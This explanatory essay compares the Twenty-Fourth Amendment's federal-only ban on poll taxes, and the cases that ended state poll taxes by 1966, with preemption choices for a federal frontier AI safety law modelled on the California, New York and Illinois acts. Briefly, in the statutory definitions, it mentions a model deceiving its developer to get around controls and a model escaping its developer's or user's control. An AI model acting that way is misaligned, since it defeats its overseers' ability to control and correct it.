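# The Twenty-Fourth Amendment's federal-only poll tax ban and the design of a federal AI safety law

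## What a federal-only rule is, and which laws govern frontier AI

A federal law on the safety of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems could regulate some developers and leave the rest to the states, or to nobody. American voting law offers a precedent for studying whether it would, and which terms would prevent it. In 1964 the Twenty-Fourth Amendment banned poll taxes in federal elections. These were fixed taxes that people had to pay to vote. The amendment left them lawful in state elections, and some states kept charging them until court rulings in 1966.

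No published author appears to have applied the amendment to AI, so the comparison is an inference from two bodies of law that were written independently. It also depends on what "federal-only" means, because the phrase can describe three different rules. Distinguishing them requires some knowledge of constitutional law and of the laws that already bind AI developers.

### How federal and state law fit together

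The Constitution gives Congress a list of powers, including the power to regulate commerce between the states, and the Tenth Amendment reserves the rest to the states or the people. A federal law on companies that sell AI across state lines would most likely rest on the commerce power. States hold a general power to legislate for the health and safety of their residents, so a company in San Francisco can have one duty under federal law and another, on the same subject, under California law. If the two conflict, federal law prevails under the Supremacy Clause in Article VI. However, Congress cannot order state officials to carry out a federal programme (*Printz v. United States*, 1997), which limits its options for enforcement.

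Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law, and it comes in three kinds. In express preemption, Congress writes into a statute which state laws it displaces, as it did for most state laws on commercial email in the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003. In field preemption, courts infer that Congress left states no room to regulate because federal regulation is so thorough. The Supreme Court struck down a state penalty for failing to carry immigration papers on this ground in *Arizona v. United States* (2012), even though federal law already punished the same conduct. Conflict preemption applies when nobody could obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs the federal purpose. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), for example, the Court held that patients could not sue makers of generic drugs under state law for omitting a stronger warning, because federal law requires those makers to copy the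 brand-name label.

How much state law an express preemption clause displaces can depend on a two-word phrase. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) contrasts "relating to", which catches any state law with a connection or a reference to the subject, with CAN-SPAM's "expressly regulates", which catches only a law that names the subject and regulates it on its face. Under several other statutes, courts have looked past a state law's wording to its practical effect, so a state cannot count on careful drafting to avoid preemption. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, one of Bullock's examples, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses' operations, which Congress had closed to state regulation.

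Congress also decides whether states may set stricter standards than the federal one. A floor is a federal minimum that states may exceed, such as the federal minimum wage, which many states have raised for their own workers. A ceiling is a federal standard that states may not exceed, such as the slaughterhouse rules in the pig case. A savings clause lists the state laws that a federal statute leaves in force. The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft of June 2026, contained both a ceiling and a savings clause. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it would have blocked, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but left in force laws of general application and laws on what happens after a model's release.

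### Frontier models and their developers

Current American legislation defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The 10^26 figure is the total number of operations, including any later training that the developer adds to an existing model. One high-end AI chip, running at roughly 10^15 operations a second, would need about 3,200 years to reach that total. Developers reach it in months by running tens of thousands of chips at once.

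A frontier developer is an organisation that has trained, or begun to train, such a model. The state laws also define a large frontier developer as one whose gross revenue, combined with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Most of the demanding duties fall on large frontier developers.

Legislators single out these companies because they fear large-scale harm. The California Legislature found that advanced systems could pose catastrophic risks through hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing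 a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

The legislature wanted to watch for such harms "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also conceded that those companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that further legislation may then be necessary. Computing power is a rough proxy for danger, but a developer can estimate it before training and so know whether the law will apply. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must reassess the definitions every year and consider, among other factors, whether developers can tell early if the law will cover them.

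Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimated that only about five to eight companies qualify, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The same article described the threshold as several orders of magnitude above existing training runs, which seems inconsistent with that count and with what companies have done since. For example, Bullock reports that Elon Musk's xAI has published a safety framework to comply.

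### The three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a frontier AI law. California's came first, and the other two reproduce much of its text, so the core duties are nearly the same in all three. Any frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, with basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Critical safety incidents include a theft of model weights (the numerical parameters set in training) that leads to death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

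A large frontier developer must also write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk and protects unreleased model weights. It must review the framework yearly and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. Its transparency reports must summarise its risk assessments, and it must send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found that other state bills, European rules and voluntary commitments share the same core of a published framework, risk assessment and risk mitigation.

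New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* differ from California's law mainly on deadlines, audits and penalties.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
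| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General |
| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Yearly, for large frontier developers |
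| Highest civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the only one of the three in force in December 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) gives 1 January 2026 as its effective date. It protects employees who work on safety incidents from retaliation if they report a serious danger. Bullock considers the law weak because a company can comply with a document that merely covers the items the statute lists. He describes xAI's framework as cursory and sees no realistic way to demand more under the statute.

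New York's act applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. It covers only nongovernmental organisations and exempts accredited New York colleges and universities engaged in academic research, and Empire AI, a research computing consortium in the state. The office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules, a power that California's agencies largely lack. The governor signed the act on 19 December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The final penalties are lower than those in the version the legislature passed in June 2025, which allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Brookings.

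Illinois went furthest on outside scrutiny. Governor JB Pritzker signed its act on 6 July 2026 (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the act's framework and transparency duties, and must publish the auditor's report with redactions. Neither party may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. Bullock still expects problems, because the developer chooses and pays the auditor and the act gives no state agency an explicit power to set auditing standards. Auditors could compete to be the least demanding. The duty to publish transparency reports has no separate starting date, so on a plain reading it begins when the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

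In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for the main civil penalties. New York and Illinois also require large frontier developers to file a statement of their ownership and contacts and to pay a share of the administrative costs. The responsible agency can fine a company $1,000 a day for a missing statement. The main penalty clause in each act applies only to large frontier developers, so a frontier developer with revenue below $500 million must produce transparency and incident reports but faces no fine under that clause if it doesn't.

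The acts also specify how they interact with local and federal rules. California overrides city and county rules adopted after the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state. California and New York allow their agencies to accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. Illinois allows this for its whole act, provided the federal rule also requires comparable audits. A developer that chooses federal compliance and then breaks the federal standard also violates state law.

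### Federal law in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no federal statute imposes safety duties on frontier developers as such. On 23 July, Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a narrower bill that grew out of the June discussion draft, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

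The November midterm elections changed the prospects for a federal standard more than they changed the law. Londono (2026) pointed out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, that any bill from the new Congress would still have to survive a presidential veto. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, dated 7 December, Smith (2026) still treated a federal standard as a possible result of the elections.

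The executive branch has meanwhile relied on voluntary arrangements and older powers. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary framework through which companies can give the government access to models before release. CSIS reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, has evaluation agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. On 12 June the administration used export control powers to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. Bullock writes that, in practice, this forced the company to withdraw the model from the public.

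Frontier developers are thus subject to general federal law, like any other company, and that law can restrict them severely. But Congress did not design export controls to make developers publish frameworks, report incidents or submit to audits, and it has not enacted a preemption clause aimed at the state acts that impose such requirements.

### Three meanings of "federal-only"

A state gap is conduct that a federal rule leaves unregulated and that states either permit or have no power to regulate. Each sense of "federal-only" could create such a gap, or something close to it, in a different place.

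In its narrowest sense, a federal-only rule covers the federal government's own agencies, contracts or funding. Congress might require safety tests for any frontier model that a federal agency buys and leave other models alone. The Davis-Bacon Act of 1931 takes this approach to wages, requiring contractors on federal building projects to pay the locally prevailing rate but not covering private projects. The Twenty-Fourth Amendment was similarly limited to elections for federal office. Such a rule could leave a gap, because a developer that sold only to private firms or state governments would have no federal duty, and whether it had any other duty would depend on the state. A contract rule could also limit existing state law, because SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body.

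"Federal-only" can also describe who enforces a rule that applies nationwide. Until 2009, only federal officials could enforce the medical privacy rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996. Congress then gave state attorneys general the power to sue under them. If only federal officials can enforce a federal AI law, a developer might break it and face no consequence because the responsible agency lacks the staff or the will to act. Bullock raises this worry about the June draft, which would have placed much of the work in the Commerce Department under a secretary who has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns. This would be a gap in enforcement, since the federal rule does cover the conduct. States could make up for it by enforcing their own laws, if the federal statute allowed them to keep any.

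In the remaining sense, a federal-only rule is a nationwide rule that excludes state rules, either through an express clause or because courts find that Congress has occupied the field. Such a rule may omit things that states can no longer regulate, such as a developer below the federal threshold, a duty that Congress left out, or a danger that nobody foresaw when Congress passed the law. The amendment was not federal-only in this sense, because it left every state free to abolish its own poll tax.

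A federal statute could both bar state rules and reserve enforcement to federal officials. If the federal agency then failed to act, no other public official could step in. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the June draft would have suspended state laws on model development for three years, but it would have let state attorneys general seek injunctions under the federal rules that replaced those laws.

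## The poll tax from 1937 to 1966: how the state gap opened and closed

In 1937 the Supreme Court ruled that a state could make people pay a tax before they voted. The Twenty-Fourth Amendment later banned such taxes only in federal elections, leaving a gap for state elections that lasted 26 months, from January 1964 to March 1966. During that time a Virginian who had not paid could vote for president but not for governor.

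### The tax and the Breedlove decision

"Poll" is an old word for "head", and a poll tax was at first a flat charge on each person, not necessarily tied to voting. Some early American states let men vote if they had paid a tax, which widened the electorate because far more men paid taxes than owned property. By 1855 almost every state had dropped both the taxpaying and property requirements for voting, according to *The Poll Taxes Amendment*, a Heritage Foundation essay by the law professor Derek Muller.

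The tax returned in the South after Reconstruction, the period following the Civil War when the federal government made Southern states let Black men vote. The Fifteenth Amendment (1870) forbids states from denying anyone the vote because of race, so white politicians looked for voting requirements that did not mention race, such as literacy tests and poll taxes. According to the Constitution Annotated's *Abolition of the Poll Tax* (2004), eleven Southern states made paying the poll tax a condition of voting.

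The men who wrote these rules were open about their aim. Carter Glass, who sponsored the suffrage plan at Virginia's constitutional convention of 1901–02, promised to discriminate "to the very extremity of permissible action" under the federal Constitution. Chief Justice Earl Warren quoted him in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Harman v. Forssenius* (1965). A delegate to Alabama's 1901 convention argued that the state should never compel anyone to pay the tax, because he wanted the debt "to pile up so high" that the people he meant to exclude could never vote again. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama quoted him in *United States v. Alabama* (1966). Until 1953, Alabama voters could owe up to 24 years of unpaid tax, so a person who had never paid the annual $1.50 could owe $36.

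Georgia charged a poll tax of $1 a year to inhabitants aged 21 to 60, but exempted blind people and women who did not register to vote. In *Breedlove v. Suttles* (1937), a 28-year-old white man challenged the tax in the U.S. Supreme Court, arguing that these exemptions treated him unequally and that the tax took away a privilege of American citizenship. The justices unanimously rejected both claims. They reasoned that no state could collect such a tax from everyone, because many people are always too poor to pay, and that Georgia could reasonably exempt women. On the second claim, they held that the right to vote comes from the state and that, within the limits of the federal Constitution, "the state may condition suffrage as it deems appropriate".

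In 1951 the Court also upheld Virginia's tax, in *Butler v. Thompson*. Justice William O. Douglas dissented, and in 1966 he wrote the opinion that overruled *Breedlove* on this point.

### How much the tax reduced turnout

The effect of the poll tax is hard to measure because states seldom adopted it alone. In Alabama, for example, about 100,000 Black men voted in 1900, but only 2,980 were eligible in 1903 under the new constitution. Besides the poll tax, that constitution introduced tests of education, employment, property and character. It temporarily exempted war veterans and their descendants from the new tests, and most of those exempted were white. These figures therefore don't show how much of the drop was due to the tax.

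The historian J. Morgan Kousser came closer to isolating the tax's effect by comparing Georgia, which already had a poll tax in the 1880s, with its neighbours. Tolson (2021), in *Constitutionalizing Our Democratic Expectations*, reproduces his estimates for presidential elections. Between 1880 and 1888, turnout fell from 48.8% to 37.3% in Georgia but barely changed in the rest of the South, where it went from 65.4% to 65.7%. The gap grew from about 17 percentage points to about 28. The comparison suggests a large effect but cannot prove one, because Georgia differed from its neighbours in other ways and a tax in force throughout the decade does not by itself explain why turnout kept falling.

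By the 1960s the tax was small in real terms, and the evidence that it deterred voters had become weaker. The House Judiciary Committee conceded in 1962 that the tax was only a slight economic obstacle for any one citizen. It also pointed out that turnout was relatively low in the states that kept the tax and had risen in states that dropped it. This pattern is consistent with the tax deterring voters, but the states that kept it also obstructed Black voters by other means. The tax very probably lowered turnout, but there is no reliable estimate of how much.

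### Statute or amendment

Members of every Congress from 1939 onward introduced legislation against poll taxes in federal elections. As the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Harman*, the House passed such bills five times and the Senate twice proposed constitutional amendments, all without result. Southern states strongly opposed these efforts, and in 1942 both houses of Alabama's legislature thanked the state's senators for "their magnificent fight" against one of the bills.

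Much of the argument concerned whether Congress could abolish the tax by ordinary statute. In 1942, according to Gillman, Graber and Whittington's *The Congressional Debate over Poll Taxes*, supporters of a statute argued that the tax had nothing to do with a person's qualifications as a voter, and opponents defended it as legitimate.

The word "qualifications" mattered because the Constitution lets states decide who is qualified to vote, but lets Congress override state rules on the "times, places and manner" of congressional elections. States control qualifications because anyone who may vote for the larger house of a state's legislature may also vote for the US House of Representatives, and the Seventeenth Amendment has a similar rule for the Senate. Congress could therefore forbid the poll tax with a simple majority in each house and the president's signature only if paying it was part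 of the manner of holding an election, rather than a qualification like age or residence.

Archer and Muller, in *The Twenty-Fourth Amendment*, find that the historical record favoured the states, since legislators had long treated taxpaying as a voting qualification. They add that the argument about "manner" could not have applied to every federal election, because state legislatures direct how presidential electors are chosen and Congress expressly controls only the timing. The original Constitution gave Congress almost no basis for banning poll taxes in state elections.

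The amendments adopted after the Civil War gave Congress another possible source of power. The Fourteenth forbids states to deny anyone "the equal protection of the laws", the Fifteenth forbids racial discrimination in voting, and both authorise Congress to enforce them by statute. But the tax applied on paper to white and Black citizens alike, and it kept many poor white people from voting. In 1961 the Civil Rights Commission, a federal fact-finding body, concluded that the tax did "not appear generally to be discriminatory upon the basis of race or ...". That finding left Congress in 1962 without enough of the evidence it thought a statute would need. The Justice Department later argued that the commission had looked only for overt and deliberate discrimination.

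An amendment avoided these doubts but was harder to adopt than a statute, because it needed two-thirds of each house and then three-quarters of the states, which in 1962 meant 38 of 50. The NAACP, the leading civil rights organisation, opposed using an amendment at all. Blackman (2012) explains in *Why did the 24th Amendment Only Ban Poll Taxes In Federal...* that the NAACP feared a precedent under which every advance in civil rights would require an amendment. It preferred statutes under the enforcement powers Congress already had.

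### Senator Holland's concession

The amendment's sponsor, Spessard Holland of Florida, was a Southerner whose state had given up the tax. He wanted to abolish it only for federal elections. In 1962 he told a House subcommittee that many senators believed state and local contests were "properly and more effectively handled on the State and local level". He cited bond issues, tax rates and referendums as well as the election of officials. He said that he and these colleagues would strenuously oppose any federal attempt to control such matters.

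Archer and Muller describe the limit as a concession to advocates of states' rights, made to collect enough votes in both houses. The concession came well before the 1962 vote. According to the Congressional Record (1962) for 27 March, Holland told the Senate that his text differed by only a few words from the one he had first offered in 1949, with eight other senators. Since a proposal of nearly the same scope had failed for thirteen years, the concession alone cannot explain why it succeeded in 1962. By then only five states still had the tax, and President Kennedy had endorsed abolition in his State of the Union address.

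The majority leader, Mike Mansfield, also helped by bypassing the Senate Judiciary Committee, which was chaired by James Eastland of Mississippi and had never willingly sent a civil rights bill to the floor. Mansfield called up a harmless resolution to make Alexander Hamilton's former home a national monument, and Holland moved to replace everything after the resolving clause with his amendment. Jacob Javits of New York wanted an ordinary statute instead, but the Senate kept to Holland's plan.

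The Senate approved the amendment on 27 March 1962 by 77 votes to 16, after a ten-day filibuster (prolonged debate meant to prevent a vote). The House followed on 27 August, by 295 to 86 according to Voteview's *87th Congress > House > Vote 193* and by 294 to 86 according to the Heritage Foundation. The required two-thirds of those voting was 62 senators and 254 representatives, so the amendment passed with 15 votes to spare in the Senate and about 40 in the House.

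With margins like these, Holland may have conceded more than he had to. The votes don't show whether he did, because they measured support only for the narrow text. A ban on poll taxes in all elections would have lost the support of Holland, the amendment's sponsor, and probably of the other Southern moderates who agreed with him. The firmest opponents voted no despite the concession. Allen Ellender of Louisiana argued that only five states still had the tax and that each state should decide the question for itself. Lister Hill of Alabama objected to any federal interference at all.

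### What the amendment covered

The Twenty-Fourth Amendment, as printed in the Constitution Annotated, covers primaries and general elections for president, vice president, presidential electors, senators and representatives. In those elections, citizens' right to vote "shall not be denied or abridged by the United States or any State" because of "failure to pay any poll tax or other tax". A second section lets Congress enforce the ban by legislation.

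The amendment bound the states as well as the federal government because states run federal elections, and a ban only on poll taxes imposed by the federal government would have changed nothing. But it covered only federal elections. The same state official had to ignore an unpaid poll tax when a citizen voted for the U.S. Senate but could enforce it when that citizen voted for the state legislature.

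Thirty-eight states had ratified the amendment by January 1964. It banned the poll tax only in federal elections, although President Lyndon Johnson said after ratification, "There can now be no one too poor to vote." Alabama, Arkansas, Mississippi, Texas and Virginia still required the tax when Congress passed the amendment in 1962, and they could go on charging it in state and local elections, from governor's races to school bond votes.

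A state that kept the poll tax for its own elections would need two registers of voters and two sets of ballots, and Congress expected the trouble and expense to push states toward full repeal. Archer and Muller judge that this pressure had little effect, since four of the five states with the tax kept it. The fifth, Arkansas, had given it up by 1966.

### Virginia's tax and its substitute

Virginia, for example, where the tax survived, charged nearly every resident aged 21 or over $1.50 a year and earmarked a dollar of it for public schools. To vote, a person had to have paid the tax for each of the three preceding years at least six months before the election. Someone who had never paid and wanted to vote for governor in November 1965 therefore owed $4.50, for 1962, 1963 and 1964, and had to pay it by the start of May, when the campaign had hardly begun.

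Poorer residents faced a further obstacle because tax officials often assessed the poll tax along with the tax on personal property. Residents who owed no property tax received no poll tax assessment and had to ask for one, according to a footnote in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Harper v. Virginia State Board of Elections* (1966). Virginia also made little effort to collect the tax from people who did not vote. It could not sue for the tax until the debt was three years old, and in practice the penalty for not paying was losing the vote.

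Virginia prepared for the amendment before it was ratified. In November 1963 the governor called a special session of the legislature, which passed separate rules for state and federal elections. Voters still had to pay the tax to vote in state elections. In federal elections they could either pay it or file a certificate of residence. The certificate had to give the voter's address, confirm continuous residence in Virginia since registration, and declare that the voter did not intend to leave the city or county before the next general election. It had to be witnessed or notarized. Voters had to file a new one every election year, and the deadline was again at least six months before the election.

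Voters brought two class actions against the certificate. A three-judge federal court struck it down in 1964, holding that it imposed an extra qualification on federal voters alone and so violated the rule that they need only meet the qualifications for voting for the state legislature. In *Harman*, decided on 27 April 1965, the U.S. Supreme Court reached the same result under the new amendment, which it was interpreting for the first time.

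Warren began with the words "denied or abridged". In his view, Virginia had abridged the federal vote of people who refused to pay, though it had not denied it, by putting them to more trouble than those who paid. Taxpayers only had to mail in a payment, while everyone else in effect had to register again each year. Virginia's own officials had defended the poll tax before Congress as a way to spare voters that burden. The six-month deadline also preserved one of the features of the tax that Congress had most disliked.

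Warren also held that the certificate would have failed even if it had been easier than paying the tax. Under the amendment, "no equivalent or milder substitute may be imposed" on people who claim their exemption. Virginia argued that it needed the certificate to prove residence, a purpose the poll tax had previously served. Warren pointed to the 46 states that managed without a poll tax, and to Virginia's other ways of checking residence, such as oaths, challenges and criminal penalties.

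*Harman* barred states from evading the amendment in federal elections only. Warren expressly left open whether Virginia could abolish the tax and require an annual certificate from every voter in both state and federal elections. The case did not concern the tax for state elections, so Virginians who had not paid it could not vote for governor that November.

### The Voting Rights Act and the Texas and Alabama cases

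Congress returned to state poll taxes while *Harman* was before the Court. Many members wanted the Voting Rights Act of 1965, the main federal response to the exclusion of Black voters in the South, to abolish the tax outright. Attorney General Nicholas Katzenbach also wanted the tax abolished but doubted that a statute could do it. In testimony that Blackman reproduces, Katzenbach was asked whether Congress could act without another constitutional amendment. He called it "very difficult" and noted that *Harper*, then pending in the Supreme Court, might achieve the same end.

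In May 1965 the Senate voted 49 to 45 against a poll tax ban proposed by Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts. The House passed a bill that included a ban, but the conference committee that reconciled the two bills removed the ban.

Congress adopted section 10 as the compromise. In it, Congress declared that the poll tax kept people of limited means from voting or caused them unreasonable hardship, had no reasonable relationship to any legitimate state interest in running elections, and in some areas had the purpose or effect of denying the vote because of race. Congress stated its view that the tax was unconstitutional but left it to the courts to make that view binding, instead of banning the tax itself. It directed the attorney general to sue "forthwith" wherever the tax violated the Constitution and told the courts to hear the cases quickly.

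Texans aged 21 to 60 paid a poll tax of $1.50 to the state, and usually 25 cents more to the county, by 31 January for a November election. On 9 February 1966, in *United States v. Texas*, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas found that the voters who adopted this rule in 1902 had meant to exclude Black people and the poor white supporters of the Populist Party, a radical farmers' movement. But the judges would not strike the tax down for that reason. The government's best figures, from 187 of the state's 254 counties, showed that 57.3% of eligible white residents and 45.3% of eligible Black residents had paid in 1964. The court thought this 12-point difference too small to prove racial discrimination, given the variation between counties.

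After the amendment, Texans who had not paid the tax could get a free exemption for federal elections. The court also noted that only 84,297 of a possible 1,495,988 had done so, or under 6%. The judges suggested that apathy might explain both this and the gap in payment. But many people may not have known about the exemption, or may not have thought a ballot limited to federal races was worth the paperwork. The low uptake is still evidence against blaming the fee alone for every missing voter, as the Texas Observer (1966) did when it estimated in March that about 4 million eligible Texans were unregistered because they had not paid.

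The court held instead that the tax violated the Fourteenth Amendment's due process clause, which protects fundamental liberties. Because voting was such a liberty, Texas had to show that the tax was necessary to a legitimate purpose. The state's main justification was revenue. But since 1947, when it stopped billing the tax with property taxes, it had made almost no effort to collect it except by stopping nonpayers from voting. The judges concluded that Texas was charging people for a constitutional right and barred the tax for "Federal, state or local" elections.

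Three weeks later, on 3 March, the Alabama court reached the same result on the ground that the Texas court had rejected. It found that racial exclusion had been the tax's sole purpose in 1901. Alabama had since softened the rules, so that arrears ran for only two years and many veterans paid nothing, but the judges called these changes "ameliorative" and "not curative". They relied heavily on the state's recent conduct. In January 1966 state troopers had delivered 600,000 brochures from Governor George Wallace to white schools and none to Black ones, as part of a state campaign to get white people to register and pay the tax. The court held that the tax violated the Fifteenth Amendment. One of the three judges, Frank Johnson, would also have relied on due process.

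These judgments covered two states, and both rested on local evidence that a court elsewhere might weigh differently. Arkansas had meanwhile repealed its tax, and on 23 February Vermont, which Congress had not counted among the five poll tax states, repealed its requirement that people pay the tax to vote. Virginia and Mississippi still charged the tax.

### Harper and the end of the tax

The Supreme Court decided *Harper* on 24 March 1966, 26 months after ratification. Virginia residents had sued over the tax in state elections, and the lower court had dismissed the case because *Breedlove* was binding precedent. The justices reversed by six votes to three.

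Douglas conceded that the Constitution nowhere expressly grants a right to vote in state elections. But he reasoned that once a state lets its people vote, the equal protection clause limits how it may choose among them. A state may set qualifications that bear on voting. In 1959 the Court had accepted a fairly applied literacy test because the ability to read has some relation to using a ballot intelligently. Douglas wrote that wealth has no such relation, so neither the small size of the fee nor whether a citizen "has $1.50 in his pocket or nothing at all" made any difference. When Virginia compared the tax to the fee for a driving licence, Douglas answered that a state may charge for many things, but that its interest in voting extends only to a person's qualifications.

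Douglas overruled *Breedlove* only so far as it allowed states to make the tax a condition of voting. States could still levy a head tax. He also declined to decide whether Virginia's tax discriminated by race, although the challengers in a companion case had raised its origins in the 1902 convention. The ruling applied to every state, whatever its history, so it was broader than either district court judgment.

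Douglas's majority opinion struck down the poll tax in state elections without mentioning the Twenty-Fourth Amendment, which had banned it in federal elections two years earlier. Blackman complains about this omission. Douglas did cite *Harman*, but only in a footnote and only for the statement that Virginia had adopted its tax to disenfranchise Black citizens.

Justice Hugo Black, who had joined the *Breedlove* decision when he was new to the Court, dissented. He disliked the tax as much as the majority did, but he thought a state could rationally use it to raise revenue, or believe that people who paid would take more interest in public affairs. In his view, the majority had rewritten the Constitution to suit its own idea of good policy. He wanted change to come through a formal amendment or Congress, and he had "no doubt at all" that Congress could abolish the tax by statute if it believed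 states were using it to deny equal protection. Congress had doubted that it had this power in 1962 and again in 1965.

Black did not mention the Twenty-Fourth Amendment either. He even wrote that the Constitution had not been amended since *Breedlove* and *Butler* in the only way it properly could be. This was correct for state elections, but it left out a poll tax amendment that was barely two years old.

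Justice John Marshall Harlan, joined by Justice Potter Stewart, mentioned the Twenty-Fourth Amendment twice. He first noted that it already banned the tax in federal elections and that all but four states had abolished the tax in their own. He therefore thought the end of the remaining state taxes was "not of great moment" in itself, but that the states or Congress should have brought it about. He later cited the amendment's quick ratification as evidence that opinion had turned against such taxes, which supported his case for leaving the matter to politics. He argued that a legislature could reasonably adopt the modern view, but that the Court should not declare the older one irrational.

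The dissenters in *Harper* could also have argued that the amendment confirmed each state's right to keep its poll tax, because Congress had considered state elections in 1962 and deliberately left them out. Neither Black nor Harlan made that argument, and no other justice treated the omission as permission. Whether the amendment helped or hindered the challengers is open to dispute.

The decision ended the tax in Virginia and left Mississippi no lawful way to keep its tax. Texas had appealed its defeat, and on 2 May, in *Texas v. United States* (1966), the U.S. Supreme Court affirmed the judgment in two sentences, the second a citation to *Harper*. Black, Harlan and Stewart dissented again.

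## Three positions on who should regulate frontier AI

Senator Holland argued in 1962 that the states could best handle their own elections. The dispute over frontier AI is also about which level of government should act. Some people want a single national standard that displaces state law, while others want a federal floor that states could exceed. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, takes a position between the two, arguing that federal law should displace only the state duties it replaces.

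None of the three appears to have drawn on the history of the poll tax, so any lesson they could take from it is an inference. The history is useful to all three.

### One national standard

President Donald Trump argued for a single standard in an executive order of 11 December 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He wrote that state-by-state regulation creates "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" and makes compliance harder, especially for start-ups. He also objected that some states force ideological bias into AI models, citing a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, and that some state laws reach beyond the state's borders. He wanted Congress to replace the state laws with a "minimally burdensome national standard".

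Only Congress can displace state law on that scale, as Jung (2026), a lawyer at the technology policy group TechFreedom, explains in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. Trump therefore acted indirectly. He had the Justice Department form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he told the Commerce Department to list the onerous ones and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. He also directed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.

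The proposal for Congress followed in March 2026, when the White House published its four-page *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The framework recommends that states should not regulate AI development, because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security. It also recommends that states should not penalise a developer when somebody else uses its model unlawfully. States could keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children's safety, their zoning powers over data centres, and rules on their own use of AI.

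The interstate argument is that a developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so one state's rule on training can determine what customers in the other forty-nine receive. Representative Obernolte called AI "very clearly an interstate commerce issue" in February 2025, according to Route Fifty's *Lawmaker warns of 'patchwork' state AI laws* (2025). He pointed to data privacy, where Congress failed to act and the states passed competing laws. An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, argued that nobody has settled what "reasonable care" means in developing a model, and that trial courts should not have to work it out.

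Some critics worry less about fifty states each regulating AI than about one state setting the rules for all of them. The R Street Institute's *Congress has fresh chance to address AI governance* describes a "Sacramento effect", in which California sets national AI policy as it has for environmental rules and data privacy. People in other states can't vote in California, so the complaint is about representation as well as cost.

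The final argument for this position is national security. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, sees AI as a race and said that losing it to China would be "devastating for global values", according to the committee's *We Must Do Both*. *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, quotes a supporter of the June 2026 House draft who warned against falling behind China "through a patchwork of fifty different" rules.

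Bullock (2025) opposes broad preemption but agrees in *AI Federalism* that the federal government would ideally be the main regulator of frontier development, since such development is largely a matter of interstate commerce.

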